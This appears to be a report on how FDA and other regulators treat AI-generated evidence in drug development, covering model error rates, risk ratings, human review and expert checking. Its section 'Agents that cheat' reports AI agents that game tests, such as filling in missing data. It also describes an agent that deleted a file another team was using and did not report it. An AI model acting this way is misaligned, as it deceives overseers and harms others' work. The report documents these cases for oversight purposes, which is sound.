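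No program can prove that someone read a scan correctly. The accepted answer, called the reference standard, often comes from experts who look at the same scan and sometimes disagree. A biopsy or the later course of the disease may settle the question, but often too late for the trial. An automatic checker would therefore be another model that reads scans and makes errors of its own. In the study of heart guidelines, the checker had the correct text to compare with and still missed some wrong claims.

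### How often do language models get it wrong?

Error rates vary greatly with the task, and the published studies often use models that are a year or two old. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested software that drafts parts of applications to begin human trials. Its authors worked for Takeda, a drug company, and Weave, which makes the software. The software summarised laboratory and animal studies for two Takeda products that FDA had already cleared for trials. It took 3.7 hours for one and 2.6 for the other, compared with an estimated 100 hours each for human writers. An experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts 70% and 78%.

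The drafts claimed that effects rose with the dose when they did not, gave an onset time of 11 hours instead of 7, and reported a decrease as an increase or the reverse. They also assigned safe dose levels to test-tube studies, which cannot establish them. Eser and colleagues reported no critical regulatory errors, but every draft left out the mandatory analysis of dose formulations, which their own definition gives as an example of a critical error. The software used a 2024 model, and a current one would probably do better.

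Filling in patient records is a more routine task. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) had a small 2024 model read German medical notes and complete the forms for a prostate cancer study. In the test group of ten patients, 8.6% of the model's values differed from the verified ones. When an expert checked study staff's original entries, 7.5% of those needed correction too.

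AI models can omit information more often than they invent it. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), junior doctors found unsupported statements in 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports that a model had reorganised. Among the 50 reports of each type that differed most from the doctors' corrected versions, missing information was the main fault in more than 60%.

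### Agents that cheat

An agent may also take a shortcut that satisfies the test without doing the job. This particularly worries regulators because the result can pass the check that should catch it. For example, if a sponsor tells an agent to deliver a complete dataset, the agent might fill in the missing values itself.

The security company Gray Swan measured such behaviour in ordinary, non-medical tasks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

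OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A sponsor could greatly reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully, but even at the lowest rate an agent would cheat about eight times in a thousand runs.

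The rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 was again among the more honest models on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, but it cheated 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Neither test measures how often an agent would cheat when analysing a drug trial.

### The case for accepting unchecked evidence

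Human-made evidence also contains errors and fraud. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, an Alabama doctor, enrolled about 400 people in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek and later went to prison for related fraud, as former FDA reviewer David Ross described in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007). Honest mistakes are far more common, as the 7.5% of values corrected by the expert in Nachbar and colleagues' study suggests. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* reports that mistakes in arithmetic and in counting patients have even reached the documents that FDA's cancer advisers receive. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, a model agreed closely with human reviewers and found an outcome they had missed.

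Published research can also be hard to repeat. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that an AI agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on American cancer registries. About 60% of the failures came from problems with the data and 11% from the agent's errors, so a failure did not necessarily mean that a paper was wrong.

If the alternative to AI is imperfect human work, a regulator should compare the two rather than expect AI to be flawless. This is a reason to accept a model that has proved at least as accurate as people at a particular task, but a weaker one where nobody has made the comparison.

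Laboratories have long used blood analysers that produce large numbers of readings a day, many of which nobody checks individually. Staff regularly test the machine on samples with known values, and software holds back extreme results for a person to review. This suits blood chemistry because a fault usually shifts all the readings, so it also shows up in the known samples. An image model can grade every control slide correctly and still fail on an unusual slide, so this precedent supports relying on unchecked results much better for narrow, repetitive measurements than for judgements about varied patients.

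Delay also causes deaths. On average, people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis live about as long after diagnosis as rentosertib may take to complete phase 3 and reach approval. If the drug works, many people who have the disease now will die before they can get it.

Human checking accounts for only a small part of that wait, however. If a pathologist needs five minutes per slide, the thousand slides in the liver trial would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Other steps cause much longer delays. In early trials, for example, data are usually analysed and sent to FDA in batches, which can delay regulatory action by years, according to Mondaq.

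Checking every output is harder to justify when there are far more of them. Reading 500,000 reports of possible side effects at five minutes each would occupy more than 20 people for a year. In its April 2026 warning letter about AI-written procedures, FDA told the manufacturer that its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) objects that this requirement directly affects the efficiency that makes AI useful, and that the agency has not explained how much review is enough. It suggests reducing review as a tool proves more reliable.

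### Why a harmful approval brings more blame than a slow one

Someone harmed by an approved drug can often identify the drug and the agency that approved it. When someone dies while a useful drug is under review, usually no one can show that it would have saved them, and they may never have heard of it. Even a regulator that weighed both kinds of harm equally would therefore hear much more about the harm from approved drugs.

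The history of thalidomide reinforced this caution. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative without better safety data. In other countries it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award, but reviewers rarely receive such recognition for approving a good drug early. Congress strengthened the drug laws in 1962.

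Patients can change this when they organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside FDA's headquarters against the slow approval of treatments, and that month the agency introduced faster procedures for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases. But few patients know enough about a drug still in development to campaign for it, and probably even fewer would campaign over how a sponsor checks its data.

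Unsupervised evidence makes the imbalance worse. If FDA approved the liver drug based on unchecked grades that turned out to be wrong, it would have to explain why it had not asked for a pathologist to spend two weeks checking them. If it did ask, and approved the drug two weeks later, hardly anyone would notice the delay.

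## How does human checking change the FDA's rating of an AI model's risk?

In its 2025 draft guidance, FDA proposes that sponsors rate the risk of each AI model and provide enough evidence to match the rating. Human checking can lower the rating if it means the decision also relies on evidence other than the model's output. It cannot reduce the harm a wrong decision would do, so a model that contributes to a decision with serious consequences may still be rated medium-risk even when people check the result independently.

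FDA has not finalised the draft, judging by its *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists new drug guidance up to 20 October 2026. A final version may have a different title, since FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

### The seven steps

1. The sponsor states the question that the model will help to answer, which FDA calls the question of interest.
2. It defines the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
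3. It rates the model's risk.
4. It writes a plan for showing that the model's output is credible, meaning that there is good reason to trust the model in this context of use.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. The sponsor and FDA decide whether the model is good enough for the context of use.

The fourth step takes the most work, and the risk rating determines how much. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for the model's architecture, a description of the training data and how people labelled them, and test results with confidence intervals. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different trial or health system. FDA also expects a high-risk model to meet stricter performance criteria. For some low-risk models, it may ask for very little.

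FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the rating and the plan with the agency before they start testing. A sponsor that rates its model as medium-risk and learns after the trial that FDA considers it high-risk may not have collected the evidence it needs.

### Influence and consequence

Model risk has two parts, which the sponsor rates separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the answer were wrong. The risk increases with either one.

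The FDA rates a model's risk for a particular use. A program that predicts liver damage could be low-risk if a sponsor uses it to decide which patients get an extra blood test, but high-risk if its output determines who can skip blood tests altogether.

In a footnote, FDA tells sponsors to judge the decision consequence without regard to how they use the model. They should consider how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong answer would be, regardless of whether the answer came from software or a physician. Human review of the model's output changes neither, so any reduction in the rating has to come from lower model influence.

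### Drug A: the model decides alone

In FDA's Drug A example, the question of interest is which participants do not need to stay in hospital after a dose. The model's output alone determines the answer, so FDA would probably rate its influence as high. A participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction to the drug where proper treatment isn't available, so the decision consequence is also high and the model is high-risk.

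FDA does not say how the rating would change if a physician also assessed the participants. It should probably depend on how the physician works. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 200 participants in a trial would have the reaction, and the model wrongly classifies two of them as low-risk. A physician who assesses everyone without seeing the model's answers also misses one in ten. If the sponsor sends home only the people whom both classify as low-risk, and the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the expected number of participants who go home and have the reaction falls from 2 to 0.2, or one person in every five such trials.

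If the physician instead sees the model's answer first and accepts eight out of ten of its mistakes, the expected number is 1.6. In both versions, the sponsor can truthfully say that a physician assesses every participant. But the physician provides a separate source of evidence only in the first, so only that version would justify a lower rating for influence. Even then, the physician and the model would probably share some mistakes, because they would rely on many of the same laboratory values.

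The sponsor could also make a wrong decision less likely to cause harm, for example by giving everyone who goes home a wearable monitor and having a nurse on call. The sponsor could then argue for a lower decision consequence, although the nurse would be checking the patient rather than the AI.

### Drug B: staff also measure a sample

For Drug B, the question of interest is whether the vials meet the specification for fill volume. FDA rates the decision consequence as high because a nurse might be unable to draw the full dose from an underfilled vial, or might combine several vials for one dose, which could lead to medication errors.

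The AI inspects every vial, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low. Low influence and a high consequence if the model is wrong give a medium risk.

FDA gives no sample size, and the size matters a lot. The table below uses illustrative numbers and assumes that the AI has failed silently and passes every vial, while staff measure 125 vials chosen at random from a batch of 100,000.

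| Share of vials that are bad | Bad vials in the batch | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 12% | about 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 47% | about 600 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 72% | about 300 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 99.8% | about 60 |

If 5% of the vials are bad, the sample will almost certainly reveal the problem. If 0.5% are bad, the sample is more likely than not to look perfect, in which case 500 bad vials will leave the factory.

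If the fault continues, staff will probably find it soon. At 0.5%, on average about one faulty batch would go out before a sample contained a bad vial. The manufacturer could then recall that batch, but some patients might already have received the drug.

The low rating for influence is reasonable for faults that affect many vials, because the sample would catch them without the AI. For rare faults, the AI is almost the only check, so it strongly influences whether a bad vial reaches a patient. To address this, a sponsor could state the smallest defect rate that matters for patients and choose a sample large enough to detect it. Staff could also run some deliberately underfilled vials past the camera before each batch, which would quickly reveal a system that had stopped working, though perhaps not one that had become slightly worse.

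A factory with no camera would have the same 47% chance of noticing the fault, so adding the AI does no harm by itself. It could do harm if the manufacturer trusted the camera enough to measure fewer vials or maintain the filling machine less often. The sample would then be a weaker check, and the original influence rating would no longer be right.

### What a sponsor can do if the model falls short

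In the seventh step, the sponsor or FDA may conclude that the evidence for the model is too weak given the model's risk. FDA lists five possible responses. Suppose the plan for the liver trial required the model to agree with expert pathologists on 90% of test slides, and it agreed on only 85%.

The sponsor could reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as ultrasound measurements of each patient's liver stiffness. It could add training data, test the model more rigorously, or try a different kind of model. It could introduce controls, such as sending every slide with little tissue to a pathologist. Or it could accept that the model is inadequate for this context of use, and either drop it or use it for a smaller task, such as choosing which slides a pathologist should read first.

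The first option lets a sponsor keep a mediocre model. This makes sense because FDA wants to know whether the drug reduces scarring, and the stiffness measurements help answer that even if some of the grades are wrong. But the added evidence must be able to contradict the model. Pathologists who simply confirmed grades they had already seen on the screen would add little new evidence.

The sponsor also has to plan the extra evidence early. A pathologist can regrade stored slides years later, but nobody can measure a patient's liver stiffness at week 52 once the trial is over. And if the sponsor chooses the extra evidence after seeing the results, a regulator may suspect that it chose whatever made the drug look best.

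### Testing the person and the model together

If the context of use includes a human in the loop, FDA wants the sponsor's evaluation to consider the performance of the "human-AI team" as well as that of the model. FDA does not describe a test for this, but for the liver trial, the sponsor could collect 300 slides for which a panel of experts has agreed on the correct grades. The model would grade the slides, and pathologists would then review its grades as they would in the trial.

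Suppose the model alone gets 30 of the 300 wrong. If the pathologists correct 18 of these but wrongly change 6 correct grades, the team gets 18 wrong, 12 fewer than the model alone. If they correct 5 and wrongly change 6, the team gets 31 wrong, one more than the model alone. A test of the model alone would show 30 errors in both cases.

Adding a reviewer therefore gives the sponsor something else to prove. Under the draft, the sponsor would need to measure how the pathologist's review affects the grades, preferably at the speed and workload of the real trial, rather than just state that a pathologist looks at every slide.

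FDA does not explain how this test relates to the risk rating. One reading is that the reviewed grades are a joint product of the pathologist and the model. If the trial's main result depends on those grades alone, their influence is high, and the sponsor has to show that the pathologist and model together are accurate. Another reading is that the pathologist's judgement counts as separate evidence, which lowers the model's influence. This second reading is hard to defend if the pathologist sees the model's grade first, because the two judgements are then not independent. It fits better if the pathologist grades the slide before seeing the model's grade, but then the model saves no reading time.

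### From engineering simulations to AI

The first three steps draw on ASME V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for computer simulations of medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the standard uses the same concepts of question of interest, context of use, model influence and decision consequence. The paper mentions a simulation of how bone changes around the stem of a hip implant, which engineers might test by measuring strain in a synthetic bone in a laboratory.

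Once engineers know the model's risk, they decide how rigorously to check it. Verification tests whether the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements. The engineers then assess applicability, or how closely the test conditions resemble the actual use. A bench test on synthetic bone, for example, may not be very relevant to an elderly patient with thin bones. According to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, the standard divides these checks into 23 factors, and users choose a level of rigour for each according to the model's risk.

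FDA staff then adapted the method for drugs. *Development of best practices in physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling* describes a proposal by FDA's Colleen Kuemmel to apply it to models that simulate how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. In 2023, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* recommended the approach to device makers for models based on physics or biological mechanisms. That guidance does not apply to standalone machine learning or AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. The 2025 draft extended the method to them.

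The risk rating transfers easily from simulations to neural networks because it does not depend on how a model works, but testing is harder to transfer. An engineer can examine the equations in a hip simulation and judge whether they describe bone properly. A neural network that grades tissue has no such equations, so its credibility depends almost entirely on its performance on test data. Viceconti and colleagues point out that validation requires data to compare against. A strain gauge can provide those data for the hip implant, but pathologists have to provide them for the liver slides.

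### What ICH M15 adds

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, has adopted a similar method in a final guideline, ICH M15. The guideline covers model-informed drug development, the use of computer modelling and simulation to produce evidence about a drug. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), ICH's regulatory members adopted it on 29 January 2026 and it took effect in the EU on 23 July. FDA issued it in June as final but nonbinding guidance, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026).

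M15 lists AI and machine learning among the methods it covers, so some AI models now fall under a final guideline while FDA's AI guidance is still a draft. M15 would probably apply to the model for Drug A, which predicts how patients will react to a drug, but probably not to the camera for Drug B, because it inspects a finished product.

M15 generally rates a model's influence as high if its results are the only support for a decision, which agrees with FDA's rating for Drug A. M15 is less clear when influence and consequence differ. The model's risk then "may be driven by the most influential of the two items", and the developer has to justify its choice. A model with low influence and high consequence, like the one FDA rated medium-risk for Drug B, could therefore be rated high-risk under M15.

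M15 also introduces a rating for model impact, which measures how far a plan departs from what regulators normally expect. For example, the impact would be high if a company used a model's prediction to choose a dose when regulators would normally expect a trial. The rating draws regulators' attention to unusual proposals even when the model's risk is modest.

Developers record each rating and its justification in a standard table, which they use in discussions with regulators from the planning stage onwards. They also specify in advance how well the model has to perform. For AI models, M15 highlights overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does poorly on new cases. It encourages testing on independent data and states that this can be essential for some uses.

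Under M15, human judgement comes in mainly at the end, when a team of experts from the relevant fields decides whether the model's results as a whole are good enough to count as evidence. M15 does not call for review of individual outputs, and it has no equivalent of FDA's instruction to test the human-AI team.

### Objections to the draft

The FDA received more than 100 comments on its draft. Industry groups supported the risk-based approach, but commenters warned that key parts were too vague to use, according to The Pharma Letter's *Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development*.

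The objection most relevant to human checking came from the Association of Clinical Research Organizations, whose members run trials for drug companies. ACRO (2025) pointed out that FDA mentions human oversight without giving any example of how a sponsor might organise it, and asked for anonymised cases from real applications, including ones that had failed. FDA presumably has some to choose from, given how many submissions with AI components it has handled. Cases would help more than further definitions, because the difficulty is deciding whether a particular kind of review counts as independent evidence.

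ACRO also asked how to rate models that feed into each other, and wanted sponsors to be free to rate them separately or together as long as they explained their choice. In the liver trial, for example, one model might select the part of the slide to examine and a second might grade it. If each were right 95% of the time, and a mistake by either made the grade wrong, only about 90% of the grades would be right. A pathologist who saw only the selected area could confirm the grade without noticing that the first model had picked the wrong spot. Rating these two models separately would miss part of the risk.

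In *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*, Al-Faruque (2025) reports that the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which kinds of risk sponsors should consider, since FDA's examples concern harm to patients and not the reliability of the information that regulators use. In the liver trial, a wrong grade would not injure any participant, but enough wrong grades could lead FDA to approve a useless drug. FDA's definition of decision consequence seems broad enough to include this risk, though an example would make this clear.

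PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, wanted FDA to distinguish between models with different levels of autonomy. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug development methods, asked how the draft would apply to generative AI. Both comments have become more pressing as companies start to use agents. A sponsor can describe precisely what a slide-grading model does, but this is much harder for an agent that chooses its own steps and may choose different ones next time.

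BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, said that sponsors often use models that belong to another company and cannot see how they work, so they may be unable to give FDA the details it wants for a high-risk model. BIO asked for a way for suppliers to give FDA confidential information. Independent evidence could also help by lowering the model's influence rating, which would reduce what FDA needs to know about it.

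BIO also wanted FDA to state that sponsors need not submit a plan or report for models with little or no risk. This would save work on trivial uses. But the sponsor rates the model's risk first, so a company that underestimated the risk could also exempt itself from the review that would have revealed the mistake.

FDA may answer some of these points in other documents. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency's drug centre announced plans for supplementary guidance on checking AI-based software used in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre is not obliged to follow its list of planned guidance. For now, a sponsor that wants to know whether a reviewing pathologist would lower its model's influence has to ask the agency about its own trial.

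## What do domain experts check in the data and the outputs?

FDA's draft gives no example of how to organise expert review, but other documents describe it in some detail for four uses of AI: predicting whether an impurity in a drug damages DNA, scoring liver biopsies, extracting data from medical records and processing reports of side effects. Experts do similar work in all four, and much of it has little to do with correcting individual outputs. They judge whether the data suit the question, decide what counts as a correct answer, settle disagreements, look for results that make no sense, and recognise cases the model can't handle.

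### Impurities that might damage DNA

Manufacturing leaves trace impurities in a drug, and some could cause mutations that lead to cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, in which scientists expose bacteria to a chemical and look for mutations. But companies often cannot isolate enough of an impurity to test it. Since 2014, the ICH guideline M7 has let them predict the result from the impurity's chemical structure instead. It was the first international guideline to accept such predictions in place of biological experiments for assessing effects on human health, according to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*.

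The company has to use one program that applies chemists' rules about structures likely to react with DNA and another that looks for statistical patterns in past Ames results. If neither finds a warning sign, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it. An expert may review that result, but M7 does not require it, so for this narrow question regulators already accept predictions that no expert has checked.

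Two programs can agree on a wrong answer. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020) report in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* that two programs agreed on 70–85% of compounds in several datasets, and that up to 90% of the shared answers were right. Their employer, Lhasa Limited, makes both programs.

An expert is most useful when the programs' predictions conflict or when a program cannot make one. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the rule-based program predicted that an aromatic amide impurity would cause mutations, while the statistical program predicted that it would not, with a confidence score of only 40%.

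The reviewers first read the reason for the warning. Amides of this kind are not dangerous themselves, but metabolism can turn them into amines and then into a substance that reacts with DNA. According to the program's notes, certain chemical groups make these amines harmless by drawing electrons away from the ring. The impurity had a bromine atom that might do this, though it did not quite meet the program's definition of a safe exception.

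The reviewers then looked for test results on similar chemicals. The amine that would form from this impurity has a bromine atom and an acid group. The statistical program's data included one amine with the bromine in the same position and another with the acid group in the same position. Both had been tested in several strains of bacteria, and neither had caused mutations. The reviewers overruled the warning, and a laboratory test confirmed that the impurity was not mutagenic.

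Reviewers can also overrule a reassuring answer. For another compound, the statistical program predicted no mutations with 58% confidence, a score at which it is typically right about three times in four. But none of its training compounds contained the part of the molecule that the rule-based program had flagged. The reviewers rejected the prediction, and the laboratory test was positive. In a third case, neither program had data on an unusual group containing fluorine. The reviewers knew that chemists use the compound to transfer fluorine to other molecules, so they correctly suspected that it might react with DNA too.

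Foster and colleagues compared the predictions with laboratory results for 17 compounds that workshop organisers had chosen because they were likely to confuse the software.

| | Right | Mutagen missed | False alarm | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs, with a warning from either counted as positive | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| After expert review | 11 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The review more than doubled the number of correct answers, but two of the eight mutagens still went undetected. Foster and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample.

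They left out three other compounds because the Ames test may not suit them. These compounds react with DMSO, a common laboratory solvent, to form a substance that causes mutations, so they can test positive in DMSO and negative in another solvent. A reviewer who knew only the test result could mistake a laboratory error for a software error.

This work requires knowledge of genetic toxicology, chemistry and drug metabolism, so it may take more than one person. M7 does not set out a procedure for it. Japanese scientific societies organised a workshop in 2016 because scientists had not agreed on how to make these judgements, according to *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*. Researchers have since published frameworks, but Foster and colleagues acknowledge that two experts may still classify the same impurity differently.

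### Liver biopsies

AIM-NASH, made by the Boston company PathAI, does much the same job as the model in the liver trial example. It scores biopsies from patients with MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. It gives separate scores for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen or "ballooned" cells (0 to 2) and scarring (0 to 4).

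EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the tool as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 trials. The pathologist can use it to decide who may join a trial and to measure whether the drug worked. FDA (2025) qualified it in December of that year, making it the first AI drug development tool the agency had qualified. Several experts often read each biopsy in a trial, so having one pathologist use the tool instead would save time and money.

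The pathologist first checks whether the sample is good enough to score and whether it shows any other disease. They then look at the slide and the AI's four scores, and accept or reject each score. Coloured overlays show where the AI found each feature.

The pathologist can reject the AI's score only if their own differs by at least two points. If the difference is one point, the AI's score stands. When the pathologist rejects a score, a second pathologist reviews it independently. If the two cannot agree after discussing it, the first pathologist's score stands.

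This rule greatly limits the pathologist's power. Ballooning is graded 0, 1 or 2, so the pathologist can overrule the AI only if one of them gives 0 and the other gives 2. Many MASH trials count the disease as resolved only if the ballooning score is 0. In those trials, if the AI gives a 1 and the pathologist sees no ballooned cells, the AI's score stands and the disease does not count as resolved.

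PathAI has a good reason for the rule. Pathologists often differ by a point, so letting them change every score freely would bring their personal habits back into the results. The validation study supports this argument.

*Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) used 1,481 cases from four completed trials and collected about 13,000 readings. PathAI and four drug companies funded the work. The researchers compared an expert panel's consensus with scores from pathologists working alone, the AI alone, and pathologists reviewing the AI's scores. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

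| Feature | How often two pathologists gave the same score | Pathologist alone, agreement with panel | AI alone, agreement with panel | Pathologist with AI, agreement with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 70% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 45% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 56% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Scarring | 62% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The AI agreed with the panel more closely than individual pathologists did on inflammation and ballooning, and about as closely on fat and scarring. Adding a pathologist to the AI made almost no difference, partly because the two-point rule let the pathologists change few scores. EMA notes that rejections have so far been negligible.

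The pathologist is still necessary. PathAI listed several kinds of sample that were missing from its model's development data, including tissue from other organs, slides with very little usable tissue and biopsies that had broken into many fragments. EMA considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part, and the pathologist's involvement was one of its reasons for accepting the tool. FDA also holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation.

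The study provides little evidence of how well pathologists do this part of the job. Most of the slides came from patients already enrolled in the trials, so few would have shown a different disease. Pathologists judged fewer than 4% of the cases unfit to score. Pulaski and colleagues also warn that a drug that works in a new way might cause tissue changes that the AI has not encountered. A pathologist might notice them, but the study did not test this.

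EMA's experts examined the training data. Only 10 of the 6,227 images PathAI used to train the model to recognise fat, inflammation and ballooning came from slides with the highest grade of fat. EMA asked whether the data included enough examples of the rare grades. PathAI had given these more weight during training and promised to keep checking them in new trials.

Scanning can also change the AI's score. When one scanner read the same slides on different days, the AI gave the same score 93–96% of the time. When three laboratories scanned them, agreement fell to 85–91%, and only the figure for ballooning was clearly above the 85% target. EMA's approval therefore covers only one model of scanner and the current version of the AI. If PathAI makes a major change to the AI, EMA may have to assess it again.

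### Medical records

Doctors' notes contain much of what researchers want to know about how a drug works in ordinary patients, but they are hard to analyse. AI can turn them into data, for example by reading cancer patients' notes and recording when each tumour started growing again.

In July 2026, Canada's Drug Agency published guidance on this use of AI, according to the law firm Smart & Biggar. The agency advises on whether public drug plans should pay for a treatment, and does not license drugs. It adapted the guidance from a text by NICE, which does similar work in England. In a 2025 statement, the agency had already adopted all of NICE's positions on AI, including the need for "a capable and informed human in the loop", according to Becaris Publishing. The statement covers AI used to help produce evidence, but not health technologies that themselves use AI, such as a program that diagnoses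 patients.

The guidance expects qualified people to take an active part throughout, from choosing the method to checking the results. Companies must declare that they used AI and explain why an established method would not be adequate. If a method without AI is easier to explain and gives reliable results, companies should use it as their main approach. They must also describe the model, its version and, for a language model, how staff prompted it. Companies remain accountable for everything they submit.

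Companies also have to show that the model extracts information accurately. The detailed requirements are based on the ways a reader can misunderstand a medical note, and Mondaq lists three that companies have to address. A model may miss a negative and record "no sign of progression" as progression. It may confuse past and present and treat an old tumour as a new one. It may also misread a term that has more than one meaning. Someone who knows how doctors write notes has to identify these problems before anyone can write rules for them or test the model on them.

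Companies must report who labelled the test records, their qualifications, how often they agreed and how they settled disputes. These details matter because people make mistakes too. In the prostate cancer study described earlier, an expert had to correct staff's entries almost as often as the model's. If the company had scored the model against the uncorrected entries, some of the model's correct answers would have counted as errors.

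An expert also has to judge whether the test records resemble those in the analysis. A model tested on typed notes from a large cancer centre may do worse on scanned letters from small clinics. The agency wants companies to describe such differences, test the model on important patient groups, and consider how errors could affect the conclusion.

Average accuracy can hide a bias between treatment groups. Suppose a company compares two drugs, each taken by 1,000 patients, and the cancer progresses in 500 patients in each group. The model misses 5% of these cases in the first group and 15% in the second, because the second group's hospitals write shorter notes. It finds 475 cases in the first group and 425 in the second, so the second drug looks better although the two are equally good. Someone who checked individual records might consider the model acceptable because it found 90% of all cases.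 To discover the bias, they would have to compare the error rates of the two groups.

The guidance treats AI that estimates whether a drug caused an outcome as riskier than AI that only extracts data, and expects companies to compare the estimates with results from other methods and with clinical evidence. But it doesn't seem to require a person to read every record. It probably allows a company to check a sample, if the company can justify the sample size and show how the remaining errors would affect the result.

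### Reports of side effects

Companies and regulators receive huge numbers of reports that someone became ill after taking a medicine. Staff have to enter the details, remove duplicates, pick out serious cases and decide whether the drug caused the illness. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brought together regulators, companies and academics to write guidance on using AI in this work. It published the final report, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, in December 2025, but companies do not have to follow it.

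CIOMS recommends that human oversight match the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. It generally expects some oversight of every process, and a company that leaves a process without any should justify this with a risk assessment and take other precautions. Simple tasks, such as removing personal details or coding drug names, may need little human involvement. Deciding whether a drug caused an illness usually needs a person, because the reports vary in quality and may leave out other explanations. For example, a report of liver damage may omit the patient's heavy drinking.

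A company can start by having people check a high percentage of outputs, then have them check fewer, or check less thoroughly, as the model proves reliable. Critics of FDA's April 2026 warning letter wanted a similar approach. CIOMS also describes when to increase checking again. If a model that picks out serious cases starts to miss some, staff could review every case it has marked as non-serious until they understand and fix the problem. When the model changes, they should focus on the cases affected.

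CIOMS points out that people are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones, so a good model can be difficult to supervise. CIOMS suggests planting false outputs in training exercises so that staff learn to look for them. It wants staff to feel free to challenge the AI, but also to accept that a surprising output may be correct. This report later covers experiments on how well reviewers manage this.

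Rare events also make it hard to test a model. CIOMS gives the example of a database of a million reports in which 10% have a duplicate. Two reports picked at random have a one in 10 million chance of being duplicates of each other. A random test set of pairs would therefore contain almost no duplicates, so an expert has to collect known ones and add them.

If duplicates are much more common in the test set than in the full database, the model's flags will look more reliable than they will be in use. Suppose a model finds every duplicate and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other pairs. On a test set of 500 duplicates and 500 other pairs, it would probably make no mistakes. If it compared every pair in the whole database, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real duplicate. Someone who knows how rare duplicates are has to correct for this before the company relies on the test.

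CIOMS also recommends looking at individual errors as well as the overall score, which counts each error equally. Suppose a model is meant to remove patients' names from reports. If it leaves in a full name after "Mr", staff may lose confidence in it even if it rarely makes mistakes. If it leaves in "AF", even an expert may be unable to tell whether the letters are someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

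### Who decides what the right answer is?

In the AIM-NASH study, the reference standard came from a panel of five pathologists. Two of them scored each biopsy independently. If they differed, a third scored it without knowing their scores. If the third agreed with neither, the three discussed the biopsy, and in the rare cases where they still disagreed, they used the third pathologist's score.

To train the model, PathAI had 76 pathologists label where features such as ballooned cells appeared, which produced 116,346 labels. PathAI's own pathologists checked about 10% of each newcomer's early labels, and if someone often mislabelled a feature, the company dropped all of that person's labels for that feature. Ten liver specialists then scored whole slides. During training, the model estimated how far each specialist tended to score too high or too low, and it leaves these tendencies out of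 the scores it gives in trials.

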